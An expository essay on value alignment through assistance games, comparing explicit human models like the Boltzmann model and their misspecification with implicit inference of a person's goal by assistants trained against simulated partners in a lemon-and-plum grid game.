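# Learning a person's policy implicitly through multi-agent reinforcement learning, as an alternative to explicit human models in value alignment

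## Helping someone whose goal only they know

The host of the research podcast AXRP (2021) described value alignment as designing algorithms that learn about and pursue the goals that users, designers and society in general intend. One approach is to write down a model of how people behave, which the system uses to infer a person's goal from their actions. The alternative, which doesn't require anyone to supply a model of people, is to train the system by trial and error alongside other artificial agents that already know the goal, until it responds usefully to their behaviour.

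*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019) introduces a small game that captures most of the problem and trains assistants to play it. Two players, a person and an assistant, share a five-by-five grid with ten pieces of fruit on it, some lemons and some plums. Each turn, each player moves one cell in any of four directions or stays put, and picks up any fruit in the cell they enter. A piece of the right kind earns both players a point, a piece of the wrong kind loses them both a point, and the round ends after ten turns. Only the person knows which kind is right, and the players cannot talk to each other, so the assistant has only the person's movements to go on.

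An assistant programmed to collect lemons helps only people who want lemons. If someone wants plums, the assistant does more damage the better it is at collecting. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same argument about real systems: a recommender that maximises engagement can promote polarising or addictive content because it pursues its stated objective well, and a more capable system will be better at exploiting any gap between the stated goal and the intended one. He proposes systems that treat the intended goal as something they cannot observe and remain uncertain about.

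### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this situation into a formal game. They called it a CIRL game, after the paper's title; "assistance game" is the name in wider use now. It has these parts:

- $\mathcal{S}$, the states of the world: where the players stand and which fruit remains.
- $\mathcal{A}^H$ and $\mathcal{A}^R$, the actions open to the person (H, for human) and to the assistant (R, for robot, the word many papers use): here, the same five moves for both.
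- $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, the probability of each next state given the present one and both actions.
- $\Theta$, the possible goals. A single goal is $\theta$: lemons, or plums.
- $P_0(s_0, \theta)$, the prior, meaning the probability of each starting layout and goal. Both players know it.
- $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, the reward, which both players receive in full.
- $\gamma$, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

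Chance draws a layout and a goal, and only the person sees the goal. From then on both players observe the state, act at the same time and observe each other's action. (Woodward and colleagues made their version harder. Each player sees only its own surroundings, and the assistant gets no separate record of what the other player did.)

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. In the notation of Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, the human policy $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$ gives the probability of each action in a state for a person with goal $\theta$. The assistant's policy $\pi_R(a^R \mid h_t)$ depends on the history $h_t$, every state and action so far. It needs the history because the current state leaves out most of the evidence: a person standing in the middle of the grid at turn five could want either fruit, but a person who got there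 by walking around two plums probably wants lemons. A pair of policies earns the joint return

$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right],$$

the discounted reward that the two collect on average over layouts, goals and chance. (The $T$ on top of the sum is the number of turns.) The goal $\theta$ appears in the reward and in the human policy but not in the assistant's, so the game scores the assistant on something it cannot see.

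Because the person and the assistant share one reward, both gain when the assistant learns $\theta$, so nobody has to program the assistant to be curious or the person to be instructive. The shared reward also avoids an oddity of plain inverse reinforcement learning, the older technique of inferring a reward function from behaviour assumed to be optimal. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark, a robot that watches someone in the morning may correctly infer a desire for coffee, but we don't want the robot to want coffee itself.

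### What the best possible pair would do

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed the case where the two players can agree on everything beforehand. They imagined a coordinator who sees only what both players see and sends each of them an instruction at every step. The assistant's instruction is a move. Like the assistant, the coordinator does not know the goal, so the person's instruction is a rule from goals to moves, such as "left for lemons, right for plums". Choosing the instructions is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem in which a single decision-maker cannot see part of the state. This POMDP has $|\mathcal{S}| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states, and for every pair of policies in the original game it has a policy with the same return.

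It follows that some optimal pair of policies uses nothing from the past except the current state and the assistant's belief, the probability it gives to each goal. In the fruit game, this belief is a single number between 0 and 1, which replaces the record of who walked where. The reduction also makes the problem exponentially easier than coordinating actors who each hold private information in general. It is still hard because the coordinator chooses among rules rather than moves. With five moves, there are 25 possible rules for the person when there are two fruits, and about 95 trillion when there are twenty.

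Laidlaw and colleagues cite the 2016 paper for a stronger claim, that some optimal human policy depends only on the state and the goal. In the corollary as printed, the policy also depends on the assistant's belief. This does seem necessary when each party reasons about what the other knows, because a person who takes a detour to show which fruit counts has no reason to keep taking detours once the assistant has understood.

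The paper's other main result concerns people who act as if no assistant were there. In its example, a person and an assistant make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ anywhere from 0 to 1. The person first makes two items in any mix. The assistant watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If $\theta = 0.49$, the person very slightly prefers staples, and the best choice in isolation is to make two of them, worth 1.02. An assistant that expects people to act this way concludes only that $\theta$ is below one half, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, those two items are worth 1.00, but the assistant now takes the person to be indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total value rises by about 4.1, even after subtracting the 0.02 lost on the person's own items.

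So when an assistant expects the person to act as would be optimal in isolation, acting that way is not always the person's best reply. In the optimal solution of the example, the person makes one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. At the lower limit, the $92(1-\theta)$ earned when both make only staples equals the 51 from an even mix. The counterpart in the fruit game is a step that gets the person to a lemon no sooner, and perhaps a little later, but clearly leads away from the plums.

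Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried this in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. The robot estimated the reward better from demonstrations that an algorithm had designed to be instructive than from demonstrations that collected as much reward as possible. Because software gave the demonstrations in both conditions, the experiment measures what a person would gain by teaching, but it does not show that people do teach, or that they teach in this way.

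The 2016 paper acknowledges a bigger problem. An optimal pair of policies is the best that two players can do if they coordinate perfectly before the person learns the goal, but nobody can program the person. If a game has several optimal pairs, one player's policy from one pair may work badly with the other player's policy from another. Researchers are still working on how two separate parties could reach a good pair by playing. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, a 2026 conference paper by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, studies a game that the same two parties repeat many times. It measures "assistance regret", the gap between what they earn and what the best joint policies would have earned in hindsight.

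### Holding the person's half fixed

An older line of work optimised only the assistant's policy. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007) described the assistant's task as a POMDP in which the hidden state is the person's goal. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) added the term "hidden-goal MDP", and a journal article by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) developed the framework at length and applied it to tasks such as finding a folder on a computer. Their definition takes the person's policy as given, along with the states and rewards, and that policy "need not be optimal in any sense". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count this as the main difference from their own model, because a person who is part of the environment has no incentive to teach. The older view is still often the practical one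 for someone building an assistant, since the assistant is the only player they can design.

A best response to a fixed human policy $\pi_H$ is an assistant policy $\pi_R$ that maximises $J(\pi_H, \pi_R)$. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that finding a best response amounts to solving a single-agent POMDP. Unlike the coordinator's POMDP, whose solution sets the behaviour of both players, this one takes the person's behaviour as an input.

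The reasoning is short. Once $\pi_H$ is fixed, the person's next move is a random event with known probabilities, like the weather, except that the probabilities depend on $\theta$. The person therefore drops into the transition function:

$$P(s' \mid s, \theta, a^R) = \sum_{a^H} \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\, T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R).$$

One decision-maker is left, facing a world with one hidden component that never changes during the round. Each move the person makes is a clue to it, and by Bayes' rule the assistant's belief $b$ changes as

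$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \propto b_t(\theta)\, \pi_H(a^H_t \mid s_t, \theta).$$

An invented example shows how much the assistant's belief depends on the last factor. Suppose the nearest fruits are a lemon on the person's left and a plum on the right, and farther away there is a plum on the left and a lemon on the right. The assistant starts out thinking the person is equally likely to want lemons or plums, and then the person steps left. If people head for the nearest fruit of the kind they want with probability 0.8, and make each of the other four moves with probability 0.05, the belief in lemons rises to 0.4/0.425, or about 94%. If the person instead leaves the near fruit for the assistant and heads for the far one with the same reliability, the same step lowers the belief in lemons to about 6%. If the person is moving at random, the belief should stay at 50%.

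Even with the right $\pi_H$, the computation can be very hard. Fern and colleagues proved that deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete (at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no limit on time), even when the assistant's and the person's actions have entirely predictable effects. They add that the instances used in the proof are pathological, because the person's actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late for the assistant to use that information. Realistic tasks should be easier.

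The formalism takes the human policy $\pi_H$ as given, but in practice nobody supplies it. Fern and colleagues list this as one of their two main obstacles, because a real assistant has to help people its designers have never met. The fruit example suggests that an assistant with the wrong $\pi_H$ can draw the opposite conclusion from good evidence.

### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, collects reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Woodward and colleagues used a form of it called Q-learning, with a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow each available action. Training repeatedly moves each estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The player then mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. The program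 learns by playing many times and doesn't need a written strategy or a formula for $T$ or $R$.

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the same procedure with several learners in one environment. For the assistant, the other learner is part of the environment and keeps changing while the assistant is learning about it. Woodward and colleagues identify this as a source of instability in training, along with each learner not knowing what the other has just done.

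An ordinary network maps only the current observation to an action, so it doesn't suit a player who needs the history. A recurrent network also passes a set of numbers from each step to the next, and training shapes what those numbers record. In the fruit game, this memory starts from zero every round, and it is the only place where evidence about lemons and plums can build up within a round. The network's weights, the much larger set of numbers that training adjusts, change over many thousands of rounds and then stay fixed. In a simpler version of the game with abstract shapes, Woodward and colleagues gave the assistant a network without memory, and the assistant never collected an object.

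These tools can replace exact POMDP solving. For example, *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), which studies how to help a person choose among options with unknown payoffs, fixed a human policy, trained a recurrent assistant against it by reinforcement learning, and repeated this for each human policy it studied. But somebody or something has to play the person's part during training, so this method also needs a source for the human policy.

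One answer is an explicit human model, a policy $\pi_H$ that the designer writes down or fits to data. The assistant uses it to infer the person's goal from their actions. Fern and colleagues estimated the policy of the particular person being helped, starting from the assumption that people are close to rational. The Boltzmann model, a common formula for the same assumption, makes an action more probable the more valuable it is to someone with that goal.

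The other answer is implicit inference. The assistant trains with simulated partners, agents that know the goal and stand in for the person, and its recurrent memory learns to retain whatever in the partner's behaviour helps earn reward. In use, the assistant observes what the person does and acts, without consulting a separate human model. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) already used the word "implicitly" in this sense. Its assistant shares the controls of a video game or a small drone and infers the pilot's private intent from the pilot's inputs. Woodward and colleagues also trained the partner. Their simulated person could not at first show which fruit it was after, and learned to do so while the assistant learned to watch.

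## Explicit models of the person and what happens when they are wrong

The usual explicit human model is the Boltzmann model, which makes better actions exponentially more likely:

$$\pi_H(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s, a; \theta))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s, a'; \theta))}.$$

$Q(s, a; \theta)$ is the discounted reward that a person with goal $\theta$ can expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks good actions. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses actions at random, and as $\beta$ grows they become almost certain to choose the best one.

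Suppose only two pieces of fruit remain on the grid, a lemon in the cell to the person's left and a plum in the cell to the right, with plenty of turns to go. The discount factor is 0.9, and for simplicity the person ignores the assistant. For someone who wants lemons, stepping left is worth 1 point. Staying put is worth 0.9, because the lemon will still be there next turn. Stepping up or down leaves the lemon two moves away, and stepping right does too, but also loses a point for the plum.

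| Move | Value to someone who wants lemons | Probability if β = 1 | Probability if β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (lemon) | 1 | 26% | 42% |
| Stay | 0.9 | 23% | 25% |
| Up | 0.81 | 21% | 16% |
| Down | 0.81 | 21% | 16% |
| Right (plum) | −0.19 | 8% | 0.1% |

For someone who wants plums, the entries for left and right trade places. Now the person steps left. Starting from even odds with $\beta = 1$, Bayes' rule raises the belief in lemons to

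$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.259}{0.5 \times 0.259 + 0.5 \times 0.079} \approx 0.77.$$

With $\beta = 5$ it becomes 0.997. The designer's choice of $\beta$ therefore determines whether one step is weak evidence or near proof. If the person is wandering at random, the assistant with $\beta = 5$ will be almost certain after this step and wrong half the time.

### Why behaviour alone does not settle the goal

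Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of watching people is enough to learn both what they want and how they make decisions, so we can't avoid choosing a formula this way. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$.

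For every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, such as one that outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward. Someone who keeps walking to lemons may want lemons and plan well, want plums and plan against getting them, or want nothing and walk out of habit. More observation doesn't help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows $\pi$ perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) that, when the reward function is unknown in this way, whatever the assistant does, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible loss.

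A preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward function. Given the simplest pair that fits $\pi$, a little extra code runs the planner on the reward function to recover $\pi$, and a little more turns $\pi$ into an absurd pair. One such pair combines a planner that always outputs $\pi$ with a reward of zero for everything. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and assumes that they grab the largest immediate reward. These pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest one. Reversing the sign of the reward function and having the planner reverse it back also adds very little code, so simplicity can't distinguish a person who wants lemons from one who dreads them.

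This requires a programming language in which the extra steps are short, which seems a mild condition. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any pair we would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, and they support this by pointing to how detailed human biases are. In anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, and changes it more for chocolate than for wine. The sign-reversal argument doesn't depend on the conjecture.

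This proves that behaviour and a preference for simplicity are not enough to infer goals, not that inferring them is impossible. Some further assumption has to come from outside the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative assumptions" and note that people must share some of them, since people often agree about when somebody is making a mistake. The Boltzmann model is a strong normative assumption that immediately rules out perverse planners. Training with simulated partners doesn't avoid the problem, because each partner also follows some rule that maps goals to actions.

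### Mistakes about actions, knowledge and plans

A designer may be wrong about what the person is able to do. If an assistant assumes that someone could have taken an action when they couldn't, it may infer that they strongly preferred not to. Steinhardt and Evans discuss such mistakes in a post for the AI Alignment Forum's series on value learning, and add that it isn't always clear what counts as an action. If someone attacks a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex, it's unclear whether the blow tells us anything about the pilot's values. Software that labels actions in video has an answer to this question built in, and we can't check that answer by collecting more video.

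A designer may also misjudge what the person knows. For example, if someone walks to a café that has already closed, an assistant that assumes the person is fully informed would infer that they wanted a walk, when they actually wanted a drink.

Mistakes about how a person plans are subtler. In Steinhardt and Evans's example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and each day she either works or relaxes. Working costs her 1 point, and the learner has to infer what finishing is worth to her. A rational planner would do the task on the first day or never, so each idle day looks like evidence that she doesn't care. After six idle days, a model that assumes noisy but otherwise optimal choices assigns a high probability that finishing is worth less to her than the effort. When she finishes on the last day, the estimate jumps back to about where it started, because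 under this model the whole sequence can only be noise. A model that also allows for hyperbolic discounting, which gives extra weight to the present, never assigns a high probability that Alice doesn't care.

Checking the model against the person's behaviour may not reveal the mistake. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring tasks predicts their actions correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the right goal but is slightly wrong about how the tasks lead to it may well predict their actions less accurately.

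### How much a small error costs

We will never have a perfect model of anyone, so it matters whether a nearly correct model lets us infer a nearly correct goal. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this with proofs and experiments. They represent the goal $\theta$ as one or more numbers, such as how much a destination is worth. The person follows a policy $\pi^*$, but the learner assumes a different policy $\tilde\pi$ and picks the goal $\tilde\theta$ under which $\tilde\pi$ makes the recorded actions most likely. The error in the goal is the squared distance between $\tilde\theta$ and the true goal $\theta^*$. The error in the model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, which is zero when they match and grows when $\tilde\pi$ gives too little probability to what the person does.

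The negative result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, Hong and colleagues construct a person whose policy is as close to the model as you like, in every state and for every goal, but whose true goal is far from the inferred one. They pick a distant goal and, for that goal only, greatly raise the probability of a tiny interval around each recorded action. The intervals are so narrow that the two policies hardly differ overall, but the recorded actions all fall inside them.

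In their example, actions range from 0 to 1, and high actions are better for goals near 1. People whose goal is below 0.001 overrate a tiny range of actions at the very top, so they are about a billion times more likely to take those actions than the Boltzmann model predicts. When the learner observes one of these actions, it infers a goal near 1, although the true goal is near 0.

Under the theorem as printed, the squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two goals. That can't always be right, because if goals run from 0 to 1 and the learner guesses 0.5, the squared error is at most 0.25. The construction does give a squared error of about a quarter of the largest squared distance, which is still large.

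Hong and colleagues think such people are unlikely in practice, and this seems right. The person in the theorem is chosen after the data is known, whereas real people have their quirks before anyone records them. The theorem also doesn't apply to the fruit game, which has only five moves and so no tiny intervals to alter.

The good news is a bound on the average error over the data that a given person would produce:

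$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s; \theta^*)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s; \theta^*)\big)\right].$$

The right-hand side averages the model error over the states the person actually visits, so halving the model error halves the bound. The bound requires that a single goal fits the data best under the true policy, and that both policies are "strongly log-concave", meaning that the graph of each action's log-probability against $\theta$ bends downwards everywhere by at least an amount $c$. Roughly, an action that becomes less likely as $\theta$ rises must not become more likely again as $\theta$ rises further. Many natural policies seem to behave this way, but Hong and colleagues found a simple exception on a three-by-three grid, where going up is best for $\theta$ between 0 and 4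 and again between 6 and 10, but not in between.

The proof has a gap. It drops a term that supposedly can only help, but the term has the wrong sign when the two policies are bell curves of equal width with different centres. The bound still holds in that case, so the theorem may well be true, but it needs a better argument.

The bound can also be very loose. For people who misjudge where their actions lead, Hong and colleagues show that the KL divergence is at most $2|\mathcal{A}|R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the largest misjudgement, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.98, the multiplier is 25,000. The experiments matter more because a bound this loose rules out almost nothing.

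In the first set of experiments, a simulated person crosses a small grid with lava on it. The far goal is worth 3 points, a closer waypoint is worth 1, and 30% of moves go in an unintended direction. The person either underestimates this risk or discounts the future too heavily, but the learner assumes their behaviour is noisily optimal. On all three layouts, small differences between the person's policy and the assumed one led to small errors in the inferred value of the goal. The same held in a version of the video game Lunar Lander, where the learner inferred the position of the landing pad from pilots who misjudged their engines or hadn't finished learning to fly.

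Hong and colleagues then had ten people fly the lander. The volunteers tended to underestimate gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues fitted one policy to imitate all ten, treated it as the true human policy, and shifted the learner's model step by step from near-optimal flying towards it. As the model improved, the learner inferred the pad's position more accurately. Some improvement was expected, because the learner ends with a perfect model by construction, but it is reassuring that the inference never got much worse along the way. The experiment doesn't show how well a model of people in general works for any one person.

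### Which errors do no harm

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines whether a learner with the wrong human model and unlimited data still finds a reward function that has the same best policies as the true one or, more strictly, ranks all policies in the same order. The paper covers the Boltzmann model, the model of a perfectly optimal person, and the maximum causal entropy model, in which people balance earning reward against keeping their actions random.

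| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if every action has some chance and the best actions are the likeliest | Wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Wrong weight on randomness only |

The middle row shows that a wrong $\beta$ does no lasting harm if the assistant has enough data, even though it made the assistant overconfident after one step in the fruit example. Many other departures from the Boltzmann formula also do no lasting harm, as long as the person's most likely action in every state is a best one. Alice doesn't meet this condition, because on most days her most likely action is to put off work that she should do.

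None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose someone always takes 1 point now over a prize that arrives five turns later. An assistant that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will infer that the prize is worth less than 1.7 points to them. If their discount factor is really 0.5, the prize could be worth almost 32. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, call this sensitivity somewhat surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor fairly arbitrarily. The three models are also not robust to a wrong account of how actions change the world.

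These tests are strict, and the 2022 paper presumed that a nearly correct discount factor might still give a nearly correct ranking. But in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) replaced the pass-or-fail test with a measure of distance between reward functions and concluded that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. They also criticise the squared distance that Hong and colleagues use. Multiplying every reward by a thousand doesn't change what the person should do, but the squared distance between the original and multiplied reward functions can be large. And if all the rewards are tiny, the distance between two reward functions can be very small even when they rank policies in opposite orders.

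Skalse and Abate appear to find inference fragile and Hong and colleagues appear to find it fairly stable, mostly because they are answering different questions. Skalse and Abate want a guarantee that covers every reward function in a class. Hong and colleagues bound an average under conditions that exclude the worst cases, and in their experiments the learner had to find only a single number. Skalse and Abate point out that their negative results can fail when the range of possible goals is narrow. For instance, if only one transition in the environment carries any reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. A crude model of people is probably enough for an assistant that only has to choose between lemons and plums, but I would not assume it is enough for one that has to work out what someone wants from a career.

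### Why people still write models down

The main advantage of an explicit model is that someone can read it and fix it. If an assistant infers from Alice's procrastination that she doesn't care about her paper, its designer can see that the model has no term for procrastination and add one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review several such repairs, including models of hyperbolic discounting and of attitudes to risk. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models caused large errors in the inferred reward and better models reduced them. Hong and colleagues conclude from the same experiments that a learner with an accurate model of a person's irrationality can sometimes infer that person's goal better than it could infer a perfectly rational person's.

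An explicit model can also separate what a person wants for themselves from how much they care about others, even though both affect their behaviour. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that each person cares about their own reward plus $\lambda$ times the average reward of the others in their group. $\lambda$ is zero for a selfish person and negative for someone who wants others to do badly. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observing people in several different groups can remove much of the ambiguity about what each of them wants. A designer can then inspect the inferred $\lambda$, or raise it and compute how a kinder version of the same person would act.

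Explicit models have become quite elaborate. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, AAAI 2026) still uses the Boltzmann formula and Bayes' rule, but its simulated person also tracks what the robot believes and can choose moves that correct that belief. The simulated person keeps many guesses about the robot's belief, gives more weight to those that predicted the robot's latest move, and replaces the others with copies of the successful ones.

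A designer can inspect and adjust each of these parts, but each also adds an assumption. The robot plans as if the person knew its belief exactly, which Li and colleagues justify by assuming that the person's estimate of that belief will eventually match it. If $\beta$ is too low, the person's moves carry too little information and the robot may never settle on a goal. The simulated person chooses moves with essentially the same formula that the robot uses to interpret them, so success with this partner doesn't show how the robot would cope with people who follow a different rule.

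## What it means to learn a person's policy implicitly

An assistant can prepare for people who follow different rules by practising with partners who follow different rules. Suppose a designer has a collection of simulated partners. Each has a type $z$ that fixes how it behaves for every possible goal, so its policy is $\pi_z(a^H \mid s, \theta)$. Before each training round, a program draws a goal from the prior and a type from a distribution $q(z)$, and gives the assistant neither. Implicit inference means training the assistant's policy towards the solution of

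$$\max_{\pi_R}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[J(\pi_z, \pi_R)\big].$$

Since $J$ already averages over goals, this is the average return over all goals and all partners. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) use an objective of the same form in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*. In their version, $z$ records how fast a partner is at each of two kitchen jobs.

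The assistant learns how to respond to a person, and it can treat two people alike if they need the same help. "Learning a person's policy" is a slightly misleading name for this, because the assistant doesn't have to be able to reproduce what the person would do.

### How playing many rounds amounts to Bayes' rule

The goal and the type both stay fixed during a round, so together they act as one hidden variable. If the starting layout gives nothing away about the goal, the exact belief at turn $t$ is

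$$b_t(\theta, z) \propto P_0(\theta)\, q(z) \prod_{k=1}^{t-1} \pi_z(a^H_k \mid s_k, \theta).$$

The assistant's own moves drop out because it chose them without knowing $\theta$ or $z$. The transition probabilities drop out because they depend only on the state and the moves. The value of making move $a^R$ after history $h_t$, and playing as well as possible afterwards, is then

$$Q(h_t, a^R) = \sum_{\theta, z} b_t(\theta, z) \sum_{a^H} \pi_z(a^H \mid s_t, \theta)\,\Big[R(s_t, a^H, a^R; \theta) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(h_{t+1})\big]\Big],$$

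where $V$ is the value of the best move on the next turn. The next belief follows from the present belief and the person's next move, so the past matters only through the state, the turn number and $b_t$. An assistant that maximises the training objective therefore behaves as if it held a joint posterior over what the person wants and how they act, with the training distribution as its prior.

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains how this calculation can emerge from memory-based meta-learning without anyone having to program it. In memory-based meta-learning, a network with memory practises on many tasks of one kind until it can adapt to a new one without changing its weights.

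Take the fruit game, and suppose every step the partner makes goes either towards a lemon or towards a plum. Direct partners step towards the fruit they want with probability 0.9, and noisy partners with probability 0.6. Goals and types are equally likely. In 4,000 training rounds, each combination comes up about 1,000 times, and some of those rounds begin with a step towards a lemon, then a plum, then a lemon:

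| Partner | Wants | Rounds played | Rounds that begin lemon, plum, lemon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Lemons | 1,000 | 81 |
| Direct | Plums | 1,000 | 9 |
| Noisy | Lemons | 1,000 | 144 |
| Noisy | Plums | 1,000 | 96 |

The assistant has the same evidence in all 330 of these rounds, so it can't treat them differently. The partner wants lemons in 225 of them, or 68%, and training moves the assistant's estimate of a lemon's value towards the average over all 330. Bayes' rule gives the same probability, although the program only played rounds and averaged the results.

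Ortega and colleagues turn this into a training procedure that draws the hidden variable, resets the memory, runs a round, and adjusts the estimated value of each action. Woodward and colleagues do nearly the same with recurrent Q-learning, but their agent's partner is also learning, so the argument above applies only once the partner's behaviour has settled.

### What the mix of partners changes

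An assistant trained only on direct partners learns from the first two rows of the table. After the same three steps, its belief in lemons is 81/90, or 90%. If the person is noisy, the correct belief is 144/240, or 60%. Training on both types reduces the overconfidence from 30 percentage points to about 8. But if the person is direct, 90% is correct, and the assistant trained on both types is too cautious.

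The broader training also changes what the assistant has to remember. When it trains only with direct partners, opposite steps cancel, so a step towards a lemon, then a plum, then a lemon is exactly as strong evidence of the partner's goal as a single step towards a lemon. When it trains with both direct and noisy partners, a single step towards a lemon gives a 75% probability that the partner wants a lemon. Further steps towards a plum and then a lemon lower this to 68%, because they raise the probability that the partner is noisy from 50% to 73%, so the assistant has learned something about this person's policy as well as their goal.

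The scoring determines whether this difference affects the assistant's behaviour. Suppose it must decide now whether to take a lemon. If a wrong fruit loses 1 point, taking the lemon is worthwhile whenever the belief is above 50%, so the assistant should take it at 60%, 68% or 90%. If a wrong fruit loses 3 points, the threshold is 75%. The assistant that trained only on direct partners still takes the lemon, while the other leaves it. With a noisy partner, taking it loses 0.6 points on average.

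Someone might instead step *away* from the fruit they want nine times out of ten. After they step towards a lemon, a plum and another lemon, the correct probability that they want lemons is 10%, but the two assistants put it at 90% and 68%. The error grows with more evidence, and after nine steps towards lemons and one towards a plum, even the assistant with the broader training is 99.6% sure they want lemons. It can't discover the mistake by tasting a lemon either, if its training withheld the reward until the end of each round, as Woodward and colleagues' did.

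If a designer adds contrary partners to the training, so that half the partners are direct and half are equally reliable in the wrong direction, the assistant's belief stays at 50% however long it watches. This is an example of the earlier result that behaviour alone can't determine a person's goal.

The proportions of training partners also matter. If one partner in a hundred is noisy and the rest are direct, the belief after the three steps is 89%, close to what it would be with no noisy partners. A person would have to step towards a lemon and then a plum five times, filling the ten-turn round, before the assistant considered them more likely noisy than direct. The mix of goals has a similar effect, so if the two types are equally common but nine in ten partners want lemons, the belief after the three steps is 95%.

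### Whether trained networks behave this way

The derivation describes the best possible policy, but a real network can learn that policy only if it has enough memory to represent it and training finds it. Ortega and colleagues trained a small network to predict tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, and plotted its memory as the tosses came in. The plot closely resembled the grid that an exact calculation would produce, with one point for each pair of head and tail counts.

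Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory more thoroughly, on fourteen small tasks for which they could compute the exact Bayesian solution. In ten tasks the network predicted the next item in a random sequence, and in four it repeatedly chose between two options with unknown payoffs. After training, its predictions and earnings were almost identical to the exact solution's. They also trained a second network to translate the first one's memory into the quantities the exact solution tracks, and this worked well. Translation in the other direction was less accurate, probably because the trained networks also retained details that don't matter, such as the order of the tosses.

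These results are encouraging, but the tasks lasted only twenty steps and involved no partner. Training can fail on harder problems. Laidlaw and colleagues used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and a fixed model of the person to train a recurrent assistant to help build houses in Minecraft, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. The assistant built essentially nothing. They think the reward was too noisy for it to learn both to predict the goal and to act on its predictions at the same time.

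### When a network learns about its partner

A network has no reason to remember things that don't help it earn reward. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, measured this on maze and hill-walking tasks. As their networks trained, the memory came to share more information with the exact belief about whatever mattered to the task, and less with the belief about things that didn't. (On the hill-walking tasks, they had to approximate the exact belief.)

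Mon-Williams and colleagues found similar selectivity with partners in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make soup together. Partners differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and how fast they served, and the agent could decide which of the two jobs its partner did. The agent had an ordinary recurrent memory and received reward only for soup. With partners it had not met in training, it outperformed both an agent without memory and an agent trained with a single partner.

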